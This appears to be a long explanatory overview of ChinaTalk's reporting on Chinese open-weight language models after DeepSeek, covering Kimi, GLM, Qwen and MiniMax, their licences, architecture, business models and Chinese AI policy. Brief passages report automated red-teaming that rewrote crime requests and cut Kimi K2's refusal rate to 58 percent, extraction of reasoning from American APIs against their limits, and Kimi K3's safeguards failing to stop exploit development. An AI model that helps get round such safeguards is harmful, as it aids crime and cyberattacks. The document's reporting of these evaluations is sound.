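# ChinaTalk on Chinese open-weight AI models after DeepSeek, 2025

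## ChinaTalk and the Chinese turn to open weights after DeepSeek

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. In 2025 it regularly covered Chinese companies that let anyone download their best language models, which the leading American companies mostly do not do. DeepSeek started the trend in January with its R1 model. Others followed, including Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes Kimi; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models; the internet company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; and the startup MiniMax.

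Jordan Schneider publishes the ChinaTalk newsletter and hosts its podcast. ChinaTalk began as a graduate-school project in a Peking University dormitory. In January 2025 it had 50,000 subscribers and had just hired its first two full-time employees. By the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, it had 65,000 subscribers and had published more than 150 newsletter editions and about a hundred podcast episodes. Irene Zhang, who had written for it on nights and weekends for three years, began to cover AI full time in July. Guest writers contributed much of the remaining coverage. Nathan Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, was a recurring guest. Lawfare, which also carries the podcast, lists a conversation with him on Chinese AI six months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Late in the year, he and Zhang co-hosted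 ChinaTalk's interview with Li Zixuan, director of product at Z.ai.

Much of the reporting starts from Chinese-language material. ChinaTalk translated an interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, two months before R1 appeared, and one with Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, in March 2025. *Kimi*, its July article on Moonshot's K2 model, draws heavily on posts by the company's engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Some of the detail comes from technical reports and other company documents, and most of the argument comes from podcast conversations. These sources give readers a close view of how the engineers think, but much of the evidence comes from people who were promoting a product in the week of its launch.

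ChinaTalk's coverage is lopsided. Its *Sitemap* for 2025 lists separate pieces on Kimi, Moonshot's long-term vision and Z.ai, but no title names Qwen or MiniMax, which come up mostly in passing. ChinaTalk also writes with Washington in mind. It says it aims to help policymakers respond to Chinese advances, and its donors include Schmidt Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

### Open and closed models

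A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file so that anyone can download it, run it and train it further. ChinaTalk and its guests usually call this "open source", but in software that term means publishing everything needed to rebuild the product. R1 does not meet that standard. The OSAI Index, which rates AI models on openness, lists R1's pretraining data as undocumented apart from a claim about the amount.

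A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a licensed partner controls. Programmers use the model through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. Developers can still sell this access after releasing a model's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions while other firms host the same model.

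A licence sets out what people may do with the downloaded file. R1 uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use and resale. Qwen3 uses Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive. Moonshot wrote its own variant of the MIT licence for K2, which requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls it "not quite open source" for that reason, though he still counts K2 as an open-weight model.

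Most of the large models discussed here are mixtures of experts. According to heise online's *Qwen3*, such a model consists of several "experts", and only one or a few of them react to a given input. The biggest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, which keeps computation per token (a word or piece of a word) low. It still needs a lot of memory, because the whole file has to be loaded. Willison's idea of a home setup for a trillion-parameter Kimi model was two Mac Studio computers at $10,000 each. Anyone may download such a model, but most users will still pay somebody to host it.

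### DeepSeek-R1 and the January conversations

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this type. It also gave away six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation, and expressly allowed others to distill R1 too.

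*DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025) is an interview with a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published in a hurry because "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected". The claim that bothered Brundage most was that R1 had shown American export controls on AI chips to be useless. He agreed that DeepSeek had learned to be efficient because it was short of chips, but said it would still have preferred more of them. If scarcity were an advantage, he argued, Washington could help American companies by taking their chips away. In a guest article that ChinaTalk ran soon afterwards, Heim and Huang added that the controls work with a delay and had not yet had time to take effect. They left open whether DeepSeek's openness would bring China any strategic advantage.

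Brundage did not expect the openness to last. He thought DeepSeek's staff and the Chinese government would both begin to question it as models grew more capable. Schneider agreed, because Chinese regulators tested models almost entirely for political content, so a model could pass every question about Tiananmen and still help someone cut power to a city. Schneider thought no government would tolerate that for long, and that Beijing would be the least willing to.

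Kevin Xu, an investor who had worked at the code-sharing platform GitHub, appeared a few days later on ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*. Xu described DeepSeek as an unusual company that could publish as much as it liked because it was funded by a hedge fund, ran its own data centre and was under no pressure to sell anything. Xu also said that a generation of Chinese engineers had learned from Western open-source software and badly wanted Western firms to use theirs. But Xu warned listeners to pause before extrapolating from DeepSeek to the rest of Chinese AI.

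### The releases that followed

That warning was reasonable in January but looked dated by summer. Alibaba (2025) released Qwen3 in April, and Moonshot released K2 in July. Z.ai and MiniMax had also published the weights of strong models by November, when InfoQ (2025) covered K2 Thinking.

| Date | Company | Model | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Eight models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters |
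| 11 July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | One trillion parameters; answers without a long chain of reasoning |
| July 2025 | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | Flagship model for reasoning, coding and agent tasks |
| September 2025 | Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Update to GLM-4.5, with stronger coding |
| October 2025 | MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | Built for coding and agent tasks |
| November 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | Reasoning version of K2, also one trillion parameters |

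The phrase "another DeepSeek moment" was used often. ChinaTalk's notes to the Z.ai interview, quoting Lambert, apply it to GLM-4.5, and Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) applies it to K2.

Hugging Face runs the site where most developers publish and download open models, so its figures are a useful check on the story. It says that before R1, Chinese AI centred on closed models and companies were still debating whether to open up. Baidu then went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent raised theirs eight- or ninefold. Hugging Face dates the change of course at Baidu and Moonshot to between February and July 2025. These figures count uploads, and one model can account for several in different sizes and formats, so they are better evidence of the change in policy than of the models' quality. The timing is consistent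 with R1 having prompted the change.

In July, ChinaTalk concluded from K2 that DeepSeek "wasn't a wild exception to the rule". The startup behind K2 had ordinary venture-capital investors and a founder who had trained in the United States, and it had still produced a leading open model.

### The December review

ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), a December review of the year, makes the case most fully. It argues that nearly every notable model from a Chinese company in 2025 was open, and that DeepSeek was the reason. It says R1 encouraged laboratories that were short of chips and proved that the world wanted open Chinese models, which made other companies eager for a share of the global market. ChinaTalk reported that Chinese engineers and executives "repeatedly attribute their open-source orientation to the example set by DeepSeek" in blog posts, on social media and in private.

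The first half of this claim comes without a list or a count, and it holds much better for language models than for AI in general. ChinaTalk's February 2026 follow-up, *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*, notes that the best video generators from ByteDance, Kuaishou and MiniMax all remained closed. MiniMax opened its language models but kept its top video model closed, which suggests that companies were deciding product by product.

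The second half of the claim rests on what engineers said about their own motives. It has some support, since the July article quotes Moonshot engineers by name to this effect. But companies could admire DeepSeek and also have more practical reasons for releasing open weights. Scientific American's expert, Chan, argues that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still spread its influence by letting others run its model, and that the chip shortage makes this more attractive. Hugging Face likewise describes the Chinese companies as aligned by shared constraints, not by agreement. DeepSeek's example probably showed that a strategy that already suited these companies could also make them famous.

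The review is imprecise about some details. It calls the K2 that ChinaTalk covered in July a "thinking" model, but ChinaTalk's July article had correctly called it a non-reasoning model, and the thinking version came out in November. The review also credits K2 with showing that startups short of capital could repeat DeepSeek's success, and then says that Z.ai, Qwen and MiniMax "followed". But Qwen3 came out more than two months before K2, and its developer, Alibaba, is not short of capital. Neither slip damages the main argument, but the review is unreliable on the order of events.

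### The state arrives late

In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's top administrative body, issued its "AI+" plan for using AI across the economy. The State Council (2025) adopted the text on 21 August and published it on 26 August, though ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* dates it to 28 August. The plan sets very ambitious adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Little of the plan covers safety. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft it, said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk".

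The plan's item on open source promises support for open-source communities and incentives for contributors, encourages universities to count open-source work towards course credit and academic achievement, and calls for projects with international influence. A passage on global cooperation describes AI as an international public good and promises help to poorer countries. ChinaTalk read this as a sign that Beijing had learned from DeepSeek to see leadership in open models as a strategic asset. That is a fair inference, though the open-source item names no company and requires nobody to release weights. By December ChinaTalk was writing of the plan's "framing of open-source models as geostrategic assets". This goes too far, because "geostrategic" is the American AI Action Plan's word, as ChinaTalk's earlier article had made clear.

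Baidu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had all released open models before the plan came out. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Lambert describes the government as adopting a high-impact strategy after companies had already given it international reach. The decision to give away frontier models therefore came from the companies, though the state had long approved of open source in general. Xu had told ChinaTalk in January that the industry ministry wanted two or three well-known Chinese open-source projects by 2025, and that the foreign minister had offered open AI to developing countries in a UN speech.

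### Xi's speech and the question of how long

In July 2026 Xi Jinping personally backed the policy, speaking strongly in favor of openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also called for early warning of risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 days before the speech. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model yet, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

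In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Schneider, Zhang and two other staff writers, Lily Ottinger and Aqib Zakaria, disagreed about the purpose of the speech. It reminded Schneider of Xi's 2017 Davos address, which praised open trade weeks before China began an economic campaign against South Korea, and he suspected that this might be the high point of the rhetoric. Ottinger, who had visited Chinese laboratories, took it as reassurance for researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. More cynically, Zakaria thought that some companies wanted to close their models and Xi was telling them not to. Zhang found the themes consistent with Chinese policy documents since about 2022 and took the speech as a compliment to open source, "for now".

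The disagreement stems from a question about capability. Anthropic had at first given its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. None of the four thought K3 had reached that level, but a successor might, and published weights cannot be recalled. The staff had outlined three ways Beijing could respond. It could allow the model's release as usual, have companies and ministries test it and patch their systems first, as Anthropic's partners had done, or take the model for the state and allow only a weakened version to be released. Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave the third response a 15 percent chance. Zhang, who had written that scenario, defended it by arguing that China has many laboratories, so seizing one model would not end China's presence abroad.

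Much depends on whether officials would recognise such a model in time. Zakaria doubted they would because, as far as he knew, regulators do not test for hacking or biological capabilities, and Moonshot would have to volunteer the information. Zhang thought the internet regulator probably had close enough contact with the companies to know. Ottinger's impression from the laboratories was that researchers meant to make models exactly as safe as the law requires and think no further about it. That makes an ordinary release the most likely outcome, and nobody in the conversation could name a procedure for stopping one.

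In January 2025, Brundage and Schneider predicted that the Chinese government would become less supportive of open models as they grew more powerful. Eighteen months later, this had not happened despite the release of several much stronger models, though Schneider and Ottinger still expected that a Mythos-class model could change the government's position. Companies might abandon open weights sooner for financial reasons, since Schneider doubted that a company that gives its models away could earn enough to keep up with American rivals.

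## Moonshot's Kimi K2: what ChinaTalk found in the engineers' own accounts

ChinaTalk's July 2025 article on Kimi K2 compares Moonshot with DeepSeek to argue that DeepSeek was no exception. DeepSeek's chief executive had refused outside investment. Moonshot, ChinaTalk noted, had shareholders to satisfy, though it had raised only about $1 billion, much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Meta before returning to China. Five investors in his previous company had filed an arbitration case against him, alleging that he started Moonshot without obtaining the necessary waivers from them.

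Moonshot was somewhat less ordinary than this suggests. Alibaba became its biggest backer in 2024, and The Wire China cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Alibaba invested $800 million. If so, most of the $1 billion came from one of China's largest technology companies. Moonshot also built on methods that DeepSeek had published, and ChinaTalk wrote that K2 "would not exist without DeepSeek". K2 is therefore good evidence that a different kind of company could build a leading open model once DeepSeek had shown how, but much weaker evidence that such a company could have done it before DeepSeek.

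### What K2 took from DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek V3 is the general-purpose model underneath R1. Liu Shaowei, a Moonshot engineer, wrote on Zhihu that his team had tested many other designs and none had really beaten V3's. K2 was already going to be much larger and use a new training method, so the team did not want to add a third unknown "just for the sake of 'being new.'" K2 also uses DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which saves memory by storing earlier text in compressed form. Liu's colleague Su Jianlin described that choice as a tribute.

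Liu listed four changes. Moonshot raised the number of experts, halved the number of attention heads (the parts of a model that relate each token to the ones before it), kept only one conventional "dense" layer, and stopped dividing the experts into groups. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), gives figures that match all four.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
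| Parameters active per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Sparsity (experts ÷ experts chosen) | 32 | 48 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Dense layers | 3 | 1 |
| Experts divided into groups | Yes | No |

Sparsity is the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. V3 uses 8 of 256, a sparsity of 32, and K2 uses 8 of 384, a sparsity of 48. K2 is therefore about 50 percent larger than V3 but needs slightly less computation per token. Su wrote that Moonshot had long experimented with 8 of 64, a sparsity of only 8, until it fixed some infrastructure problems and could go higher. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi Team found that a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less computation than a sparsity of 8 to reach the same error, but only 1.15 times less than a sparsity of 32. Most of the gain came from reaching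 DeepSeek's sparsity of 32, and going from 32 to 48 saved about another 13 percent.

The cut in attention heads had more to do with how people would use the model. With an input of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads back to 128 would increase the computation needed to run K2 by 83 percent. The error during testing would fall by only roughly 1 percent. That improvement is too small to justify the extra computation in an agentic model, which has to process long records of its own work.

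ChinaTalk was imprecise when it wrote that K2 "essentially copied" DeepSeek's way of dividing work among chips. Moonshot used the same basic techniques in training, but it rejected DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, because it would have doubled the memory needed for parameters. Moonshot mainly copied the design of DeepSeek's model.

ChinaTalk also barely mentioned the new training method, which was probably Moonshot's most original contribution. An optimizer adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text. Moonshot used one called Muon, which gets more out of the same text than the standard AdamW but tends to make attention scores explode. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores passed 1,000, high enough to ruin a training run. Moonshot's fix, MuonClip, checks the largest score in each attention head and, if it exceeds 100, shrinks the two sets of weights that produce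 it. If the score is 400, for example, halving both sets cuts their product to a quarter and brings the score back to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip without any sudden jumps in error.

ChinaTalk relied on Lambert to judge K2's quality. He called it the best open model available "by a clear margin" and named four tests on which it beat V3. Moonshot's figures also show K2 ahead of V3, by 65.8 to 38.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, but by only 49.5 to 46.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored higher than K2 on SWE-bench, at about 72.5.

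Moonshot overstated its results on tool use. It claimed that K2 beat every rival on two tests, but in its own results GPT-4.1 scored 80.1 on one of them, ACEBench, and K2 scored 76.5. A public leaderboard on which users compare anonymous answers is better evidence of K2's quality. On 17 July it ranked K2 first among open models and fifth overall.

### How Moonshot made its tool-use data

People rarely write down every step of a task they do with software, so there is little natural text from which a model can learn to use tools. Moonshot manufactured it. ChinaTalk translated a Zhihu post by the engineer Flood Sung that describes the process, and the technical report fills in the details:

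1. A model generates hundreds of scenarios, such as ordering food or posting on social media.
2. For these scenarios it invents tools, each with a description and rules for use. Moonshot ended up with more than 20,000 invented tools and added over 3,000 real ones from GitHub.
3. Moonshot creates agents by combining different sets of tools with different standing instructions.
4. Each agent gets tasks, from simple to complex, with a marking scheme that says what counts as success.
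5. A model plays the user, with a personality and a style of speech, and talks to the agent.
6. Another program plays the tools. It returns plausible results, remembers what has changed and sometimes makes a call fail.
7. A model marks the whole exchange against the scheme, and Moonshot keeps only the successes for training.

The accounts give different numbers of agents. Sung wrote of hundreds of thousands, the technical report mentions thousands, and Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2*, mentions hundreds. The figures may refer to different things, but ChinaTalk relied only on Sung's, the largest.

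ChinaTalk correctly concluded that Moonshot had trained K2 on massive amounts of synthetic data made to resemble real applications, but it left out the training that was not simulated. For programming, Moonshot took real bug reports and code changes from GitHub and ran the model's code against real tests, in a system that could handle more than 10,000 such environments at once. Real tests reduce a problem with simulated tools, which can be wrong about what would have happened and so teach the model their mistakes.

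### Why Moonshot opened its model

In February 2024 Yang did not expect open models to catch up with closed ones soon. He told Tencent News that closed projects attracted the talent and capital, while many open contributions had never been properly tested at scale. He said that if he had a leading model, opening it would most likely be unreasonable, because "it's usually the laggards who might do that". Moonshot's early Kimi models were closed.

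Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, gave three reasons for opening K2. Opening the model brought far more attention than another closed service would have. Outside developers also did work that Moonshot had no staff for, and within 24 hours they had a compressed version of K2 running on Apple's machine-learning software. The most important reason, in Wong's view, was that openness forces a company to build a better model, because it can no longer hide a weak one behind product tricks once anyone can download the weights and check the results.

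The weights let outsiders check K2's scores, but not the data behind them. The licence's naming rule also kept some of the credit for Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the rule's thresholds as more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Wong's wish for recognition fits Moonshot's change in marketing strategy. According to the analytics firm AppGrowing, Moonshot spent more on advertising in 2024 than any other Chinese AI company, and users of the video sites Bilibili and Kuaishou complained about the endless Kimi ads. In February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot dropped most of its advertising on other companies' platforms and put the resources into its models. Wong said DeepSeek had proved that "capability was the best form of advertisement".

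ChinaTalk thought DeepSeek's success had probably changed minds at Moonshot, but noted that Yang had not publicly revised his view. Yang's old theory also fits the facts quite well. Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, told The Wire China that Moonshot had lost momentum after DeepSeek's breakthrough. When Moonshot opened K2, it was behind the best American companies and had lost its standing in China, which is roughly when Yang had said a company would open its models. But he was wrong about how much a lagging company could gain by doing so.

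### Censorship and safety

ChinaTalk tried to discuss 1989 with K2 in Moonshot's own chat interface, and the model pulled up sources and then hesitated. ChinaTalk expected a way around this because the search company Perplexity had announced plans to post-train K2 for its own users, as it had done with R1 to remove censorship.

One conversation in a company's own app is not enough to distinguish what the model has learned from what the app filters out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later systematically measured how often answers from K2's successor, K2 Thinking, agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26 percent in Chinese, as high as for the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7 percent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A foreign company serving English-speaking customers would therefore see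 this problem much less often than ChinaTalk's test suggests.

Moonshot tested whether K2 would help with crime, which ChinaTalk did not. K2 passed every test that used a plainly worded request. When an automated attacker kept rewriting the request, the pass rate fell to 58 percent, still well above V3's 21 percent. Moonshot used only three to six prompts for each type of crime and method of attack, so the exact figures mean little, but the drop is too big to be chance. Anyone with the weights can run such an attack as often as they like without being monitored.

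### Chip shortages or distillation?

ChinaTalk attributed K2's design to China's shortage of computing power, which it said pushes Chinese teams towards new algorithms. None of the engineers it quoted said this. The design fits that explanation, since higher sparsity, fewer attention heads and Muon all save computation, and Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800, a chip slowed down to meet American export rules. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, later gave the same explanation, though she has an interest in promoting it. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, quotes her as saying that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to focus on research and efficiency.

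American companies give a less flattering account. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of "illicit" distillation, a possibility that ChinaTalk's July explanation did not mention.

Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in July 2026, that distillation gave Chinese companies a big advantage, though he did not credit it with all of their success. He thought the advantage had grown with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Building those tasks is expensive, and Thompson argued that Chinese companies could skip much of the expense by using American models as teachers. He proposed letting American companies do the same, through a law that would bar terms of service from forbidding distillation.

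In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert replied that Thompson had identified the wrong stage of training. He wrote that Chinese companies do get around the intended limits of American APIs to extract a model's reasoning, then train their own models on perhaps a million of these examples. This shapes a model's initial behavior in a new field and explains why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. In Lambert's view, distillation matters less each year because the reinforcement learning that follows accounts for a growing share of the final performance.

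In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, Lambert added that a big reinforcement-learning run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that paying Anthropic's best model to grade them would be extremely expensive and slow. Stronger models also don't reliably produce better training examples. The leading open collection of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Qwen model, and researchers who tried stronger models have mostly failed to get better results.

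Lambert is more convincing about how the training works. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) described the same division a month before Thompson wrote. It draws on experience at Beren's company, Zyphra, which also distills because it is much cheaper than paying human experts. K2 also fits Lambert's account better. Moonshot built its own coding environments and says it used its earlier K1.5 and other in-house models to generate the candidate answers for K2's instruction training. But it does not say which models it used to simulate the users and judge the results in the tool-use data, and Thompson was writing about practice a year after K2.

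Nobody outside the companies knows how large the boost from distillation is. Brand doubted that anyone would ever publish the comparison, because a company would have to show how it got the data. Lambert also concedes that distillation can gain a company a few months in a field where the Americans are far ahead. That matters a lot to a company trying to catch up. But copying Claude's answers cannot produce MuonClip or a sparser design, so ChinaTalk's explanation is sound for the first large training run, but it has to include distillation to account for what came after.

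### K2 Thinking and Kimi K3

ChinaTalk forecast a reasoning model based on K2, followed by more large models. The forecast was likely to come true, since Moonshot had said in its launch post that it planned to add thinking and vision. K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, the model could make hundreds of tool calls in a row, reasoning between them.

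CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2, against 54.8 for V3.1, 63.0 for GPT-5 and 66.7 for Opus 4. These scores are not comparable with Moonshot's for the original K2, because the test set-ups differ. ChinaTalk had also thought K2 would likely see "strong uptake by users", but K2 Thinking did not at first. A month after release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point.

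Kimi K3 made a much bigger impression in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gave it 57 points on its overall index, 13 more than K2.6, the version before it. That put K3 in third place, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also gave false answers more readily than K2.6, with a hallucination rate of 51 percent, up from 39. K3 was no longer cheap, at an average of $0.94 per test task, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and three times as much as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Brand, who used K3 for his own programming, found its code simpler and more readable than that of OpenAI's Codex, but Codex then caught cases K3 had missed.

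Moonshot kept raising the sparsity of its models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, a ratio of 56. But NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 104 billion active parameters, more than three times K2's, so each token takes far more computation. A company as short of chips as ChinaTalk described in 2025 would struggle to train and serve such a model. Lambert believes Chinese companies have since obtained much more computing power, partly by using chips in countries such as Malaysia, so scarcity probably explains less about K3 than about K2.

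K3 lagged furthest behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at developing exploits and at attacking a simulated company network. It was still the best open-weight model at such tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not stop it from doing either. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as planned.

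## Z.ai and MiniMax: why they release weights, how they earn money and what they say about safety

ChinaTalk had to rely mostly on engineers' posts for Moonshot, but at Z.ai it could question an executive, Li Zixuan. Schneider, Zhang and Lambert interviewed Li on 29 October 2025 and published the conversation in November. Li ran Z.ai's overseas API, coding subscription, chatbot and model evaluation. The machine-made transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* garbles many names, so it is more reliable for Li's meaning than for the exact words.

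### Why Z.ai opened its best model

Z.ai began in 2019 with a search service for academic papers and moved to language models the next year. In 2024 it kept its best model closed and concentrated on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, where it ranked somewhere between sixth and ninth. In 2025, agents such as Manus and Anthropic's Claude Code led Li's colleagues to decide that coding and multi-step tasks were worth more to customers than chat. For GLM-4.5 they trained three specialist models and distilled them into a single model that could reason, write code and use tools. Z.ai was distilling its own models, so this differs from the distillation that Anthropic complains about.

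Li named contributing to research as the top reason for releasing weights, but spent much longer on the commercial reasons. American companies will not send their data to a Chinese company's API, but they may run a Chinese model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks. Lambert's experience supported this. His institute would not let him sign up for Z.ai's API, but he used several Chinese models to produce training data for his own models.

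An American company that downloads GLM pays Z.ai nothing, but Li said Z.ai benefits through its reputation, including in China. Chinese technology media follow what people like Andrej Karpathy, Sam Altman and Elon Musk post about models, and Chinese companies consider a model's standing abroad before they buy. Z.ai had neglected foreign audiences while it thought its job was to sell directly to Chinese enterprises. Then R1 showed that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API. Moonshot's engineers drew the same conclusion from R1.

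Schneider and Lambert were surprised by how circular this was, with Chinese media covering the Chinese models that Americans were talking about. But Li gave no example of a Chinese customer who had bought GLM because Americans praised it. Z.ai was also still not widely known, with about 20,000 followers on X against roughly a million for DeepSeek. The day before the interview, Li had spoken to a German professor who knew of Llama, Qwen and Mistral but had not heard of GLM. Li suspected that many students at Tsinghua, the university Z.ai came out of, had not heard of it either.

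### Selling a model that anyone can host

Customers often asked Li what Z.ai's paid service offered that the free weights did not. The answer was better engineering around the same model, with faster output, built-in search and connections to other tools. This advantage is small because a rival hosting the same model can also buy fast chips and add a search tool.

China's own market was difficult for a different reason. Some Chinese companies refuse to send data to any outside provider, even Alibaba, and run models on their own hardware. According to Li, these companies usually ask for DeepSeek, which any contractor can install without DeepSeek's involvement. Other companies will use an API and weigh performance against price. Li thought ByteDance dominated that business. Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed to have something to sell.

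Z.ai's best answer so far was a subscription, the GLM Coding Plan. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and can use GLM inside other companies' coding tools, including Claude Code. Li said a single round of work in Claude Code might consume a million tokens, and that subscribers liked not having to think about their usage. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists Z.ai's prices for August 2026. A million tokens of input cost $1.40 through the API, or $0.26 if Z.ai's system had already stored them. The cheapest subscription cost $18 a month, which would buy about 13 to 69 such rounds at API prices, not counting the model's output. A busy programmer could use that many in days. The plan therefore makes money only if most subscribers use much less, or if Z.ai's real costs are far below its prices.

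Li was optimistic because the market was growing so fast that Z.ai did not need most of it. Winning even 5 percent of Claude Code's users would give it a huge business. Z.ai had also trained GLM-4.6 for role-playing, in which a user describes a character at length and the model stays in that character. GLM-4.5 had been weak at this because it tended to stop following the description.

India had the most overseas users, but the United States brought in half of overseas revenue because Americans bought the more expensive plans. Z.ai trained its models in China but served these customers from Singapore because they wanted their data stored outside China. Americans were therefore willing to pay a Chinese company for a coding assistant, even if many larger firms would not give it access to their data. Li did not say how large overseas revenue was, so the American half could still be small.

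### What the share prospectuses add

Companies have an incentive to talk up their business both on podcasts and in prospectuses, but securities law requires a prospectus to disclose facts that matter to investors. Zhipu, as Z.ai is still known in China, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI says Zhipu listed on 8 January and was then valued at $7 billion. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* compared the two companies' filings.

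| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Main business | Access to its models, mostly for organisations | Consumer apps, led by the companion app Talkie |
| Customers | Telecoms companies, other public bodies, private firms | More than 212 million people in the first nine months of 2025 |
| Computing | Top five suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies | No training clusters of its own |
| Route to more general AI | Language models | Models that combine text, sound, images and video |

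Zhipu's domestic business looks quite different from the one Li described. In the first nine months of 2025, 13.6 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines came from telecoms, a sector that state-owned companies dominate, and another 29.4 percent came from other public-sector clients. Its second-biggest customer was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. It also had private customers, such as the dairy company Mengniu, which used Zhipu's model for an "AI nutritionist". The prospectus does not give the public sector's share of total revenue, but ChinaTalk reasonably concluded that it was significant.

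According to the filing, Zhipu also ranked second in China's language model market in 2024, with a 6.6 percent share, behind the partly state-owned iFlytek. Openness may have won Zhipu programmers abroad, but the company had already built a substantial business at home while its best model was still closed. A provincial telecoms company is also less likely than a startup to choose a supplier based on posts by developers like Karpathy. Li was responsible for the overseas platform, which probably explains the emphasis on openness. The market figures need some caution because they predate R1 and the top five do not include ByteDance, which Li considered dominant in API sales by late 2025.

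In those nine months, Zhipu earned almost 18 million yuan (about $2.6 million) from installing models in Malaysia and Singapore, partly for national AI projects, but only 860,000 yuan from doing so in the United States. This supports the view that American organisations that run GLM themselves rarely pay Zhipu for help. Li's statement that half of overseas revenue was American seems to refer to the subscriptions and API, so these figures do not contradict it.

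Zhipu told investors that open models would drive technical innovation and collaboration, while closed models would "take the lead in commercial applications and enterprise services". ChinaTalk summarised this as a belief that neither side would win. But the forecast implies that closed models would earn most of the money, even though Zhipu's own flagship was open. Investors could fairly read it as a warning that Zhipu might close its best models again.

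### MiniMax

ChinaTalk wrote very little about MiniMax's models in 2025. Even the prospectus article, its most detailed look at the company, does not mention the open-weight M2 or explain why MiniMax released it. According to the article, MiniMax's highest-earning product is Talkie, called Xingye in China, which lets people chat with AI characters. It had 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 5.6 million for Hailuo AI, the company's video generator.

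The average Talkie customer paid $5 over the nine months, less than in 2024, as MiniMax expanded into countries where people have less to spend. ChinaTalk called this a business with "razor-thin margins", but its figures are for spending per customer and do not directly measure profit. MiniMax kept costs down by renting all its training hardware from Chinese and Singaporean suppliers and by cutting marketing by 90 percent.

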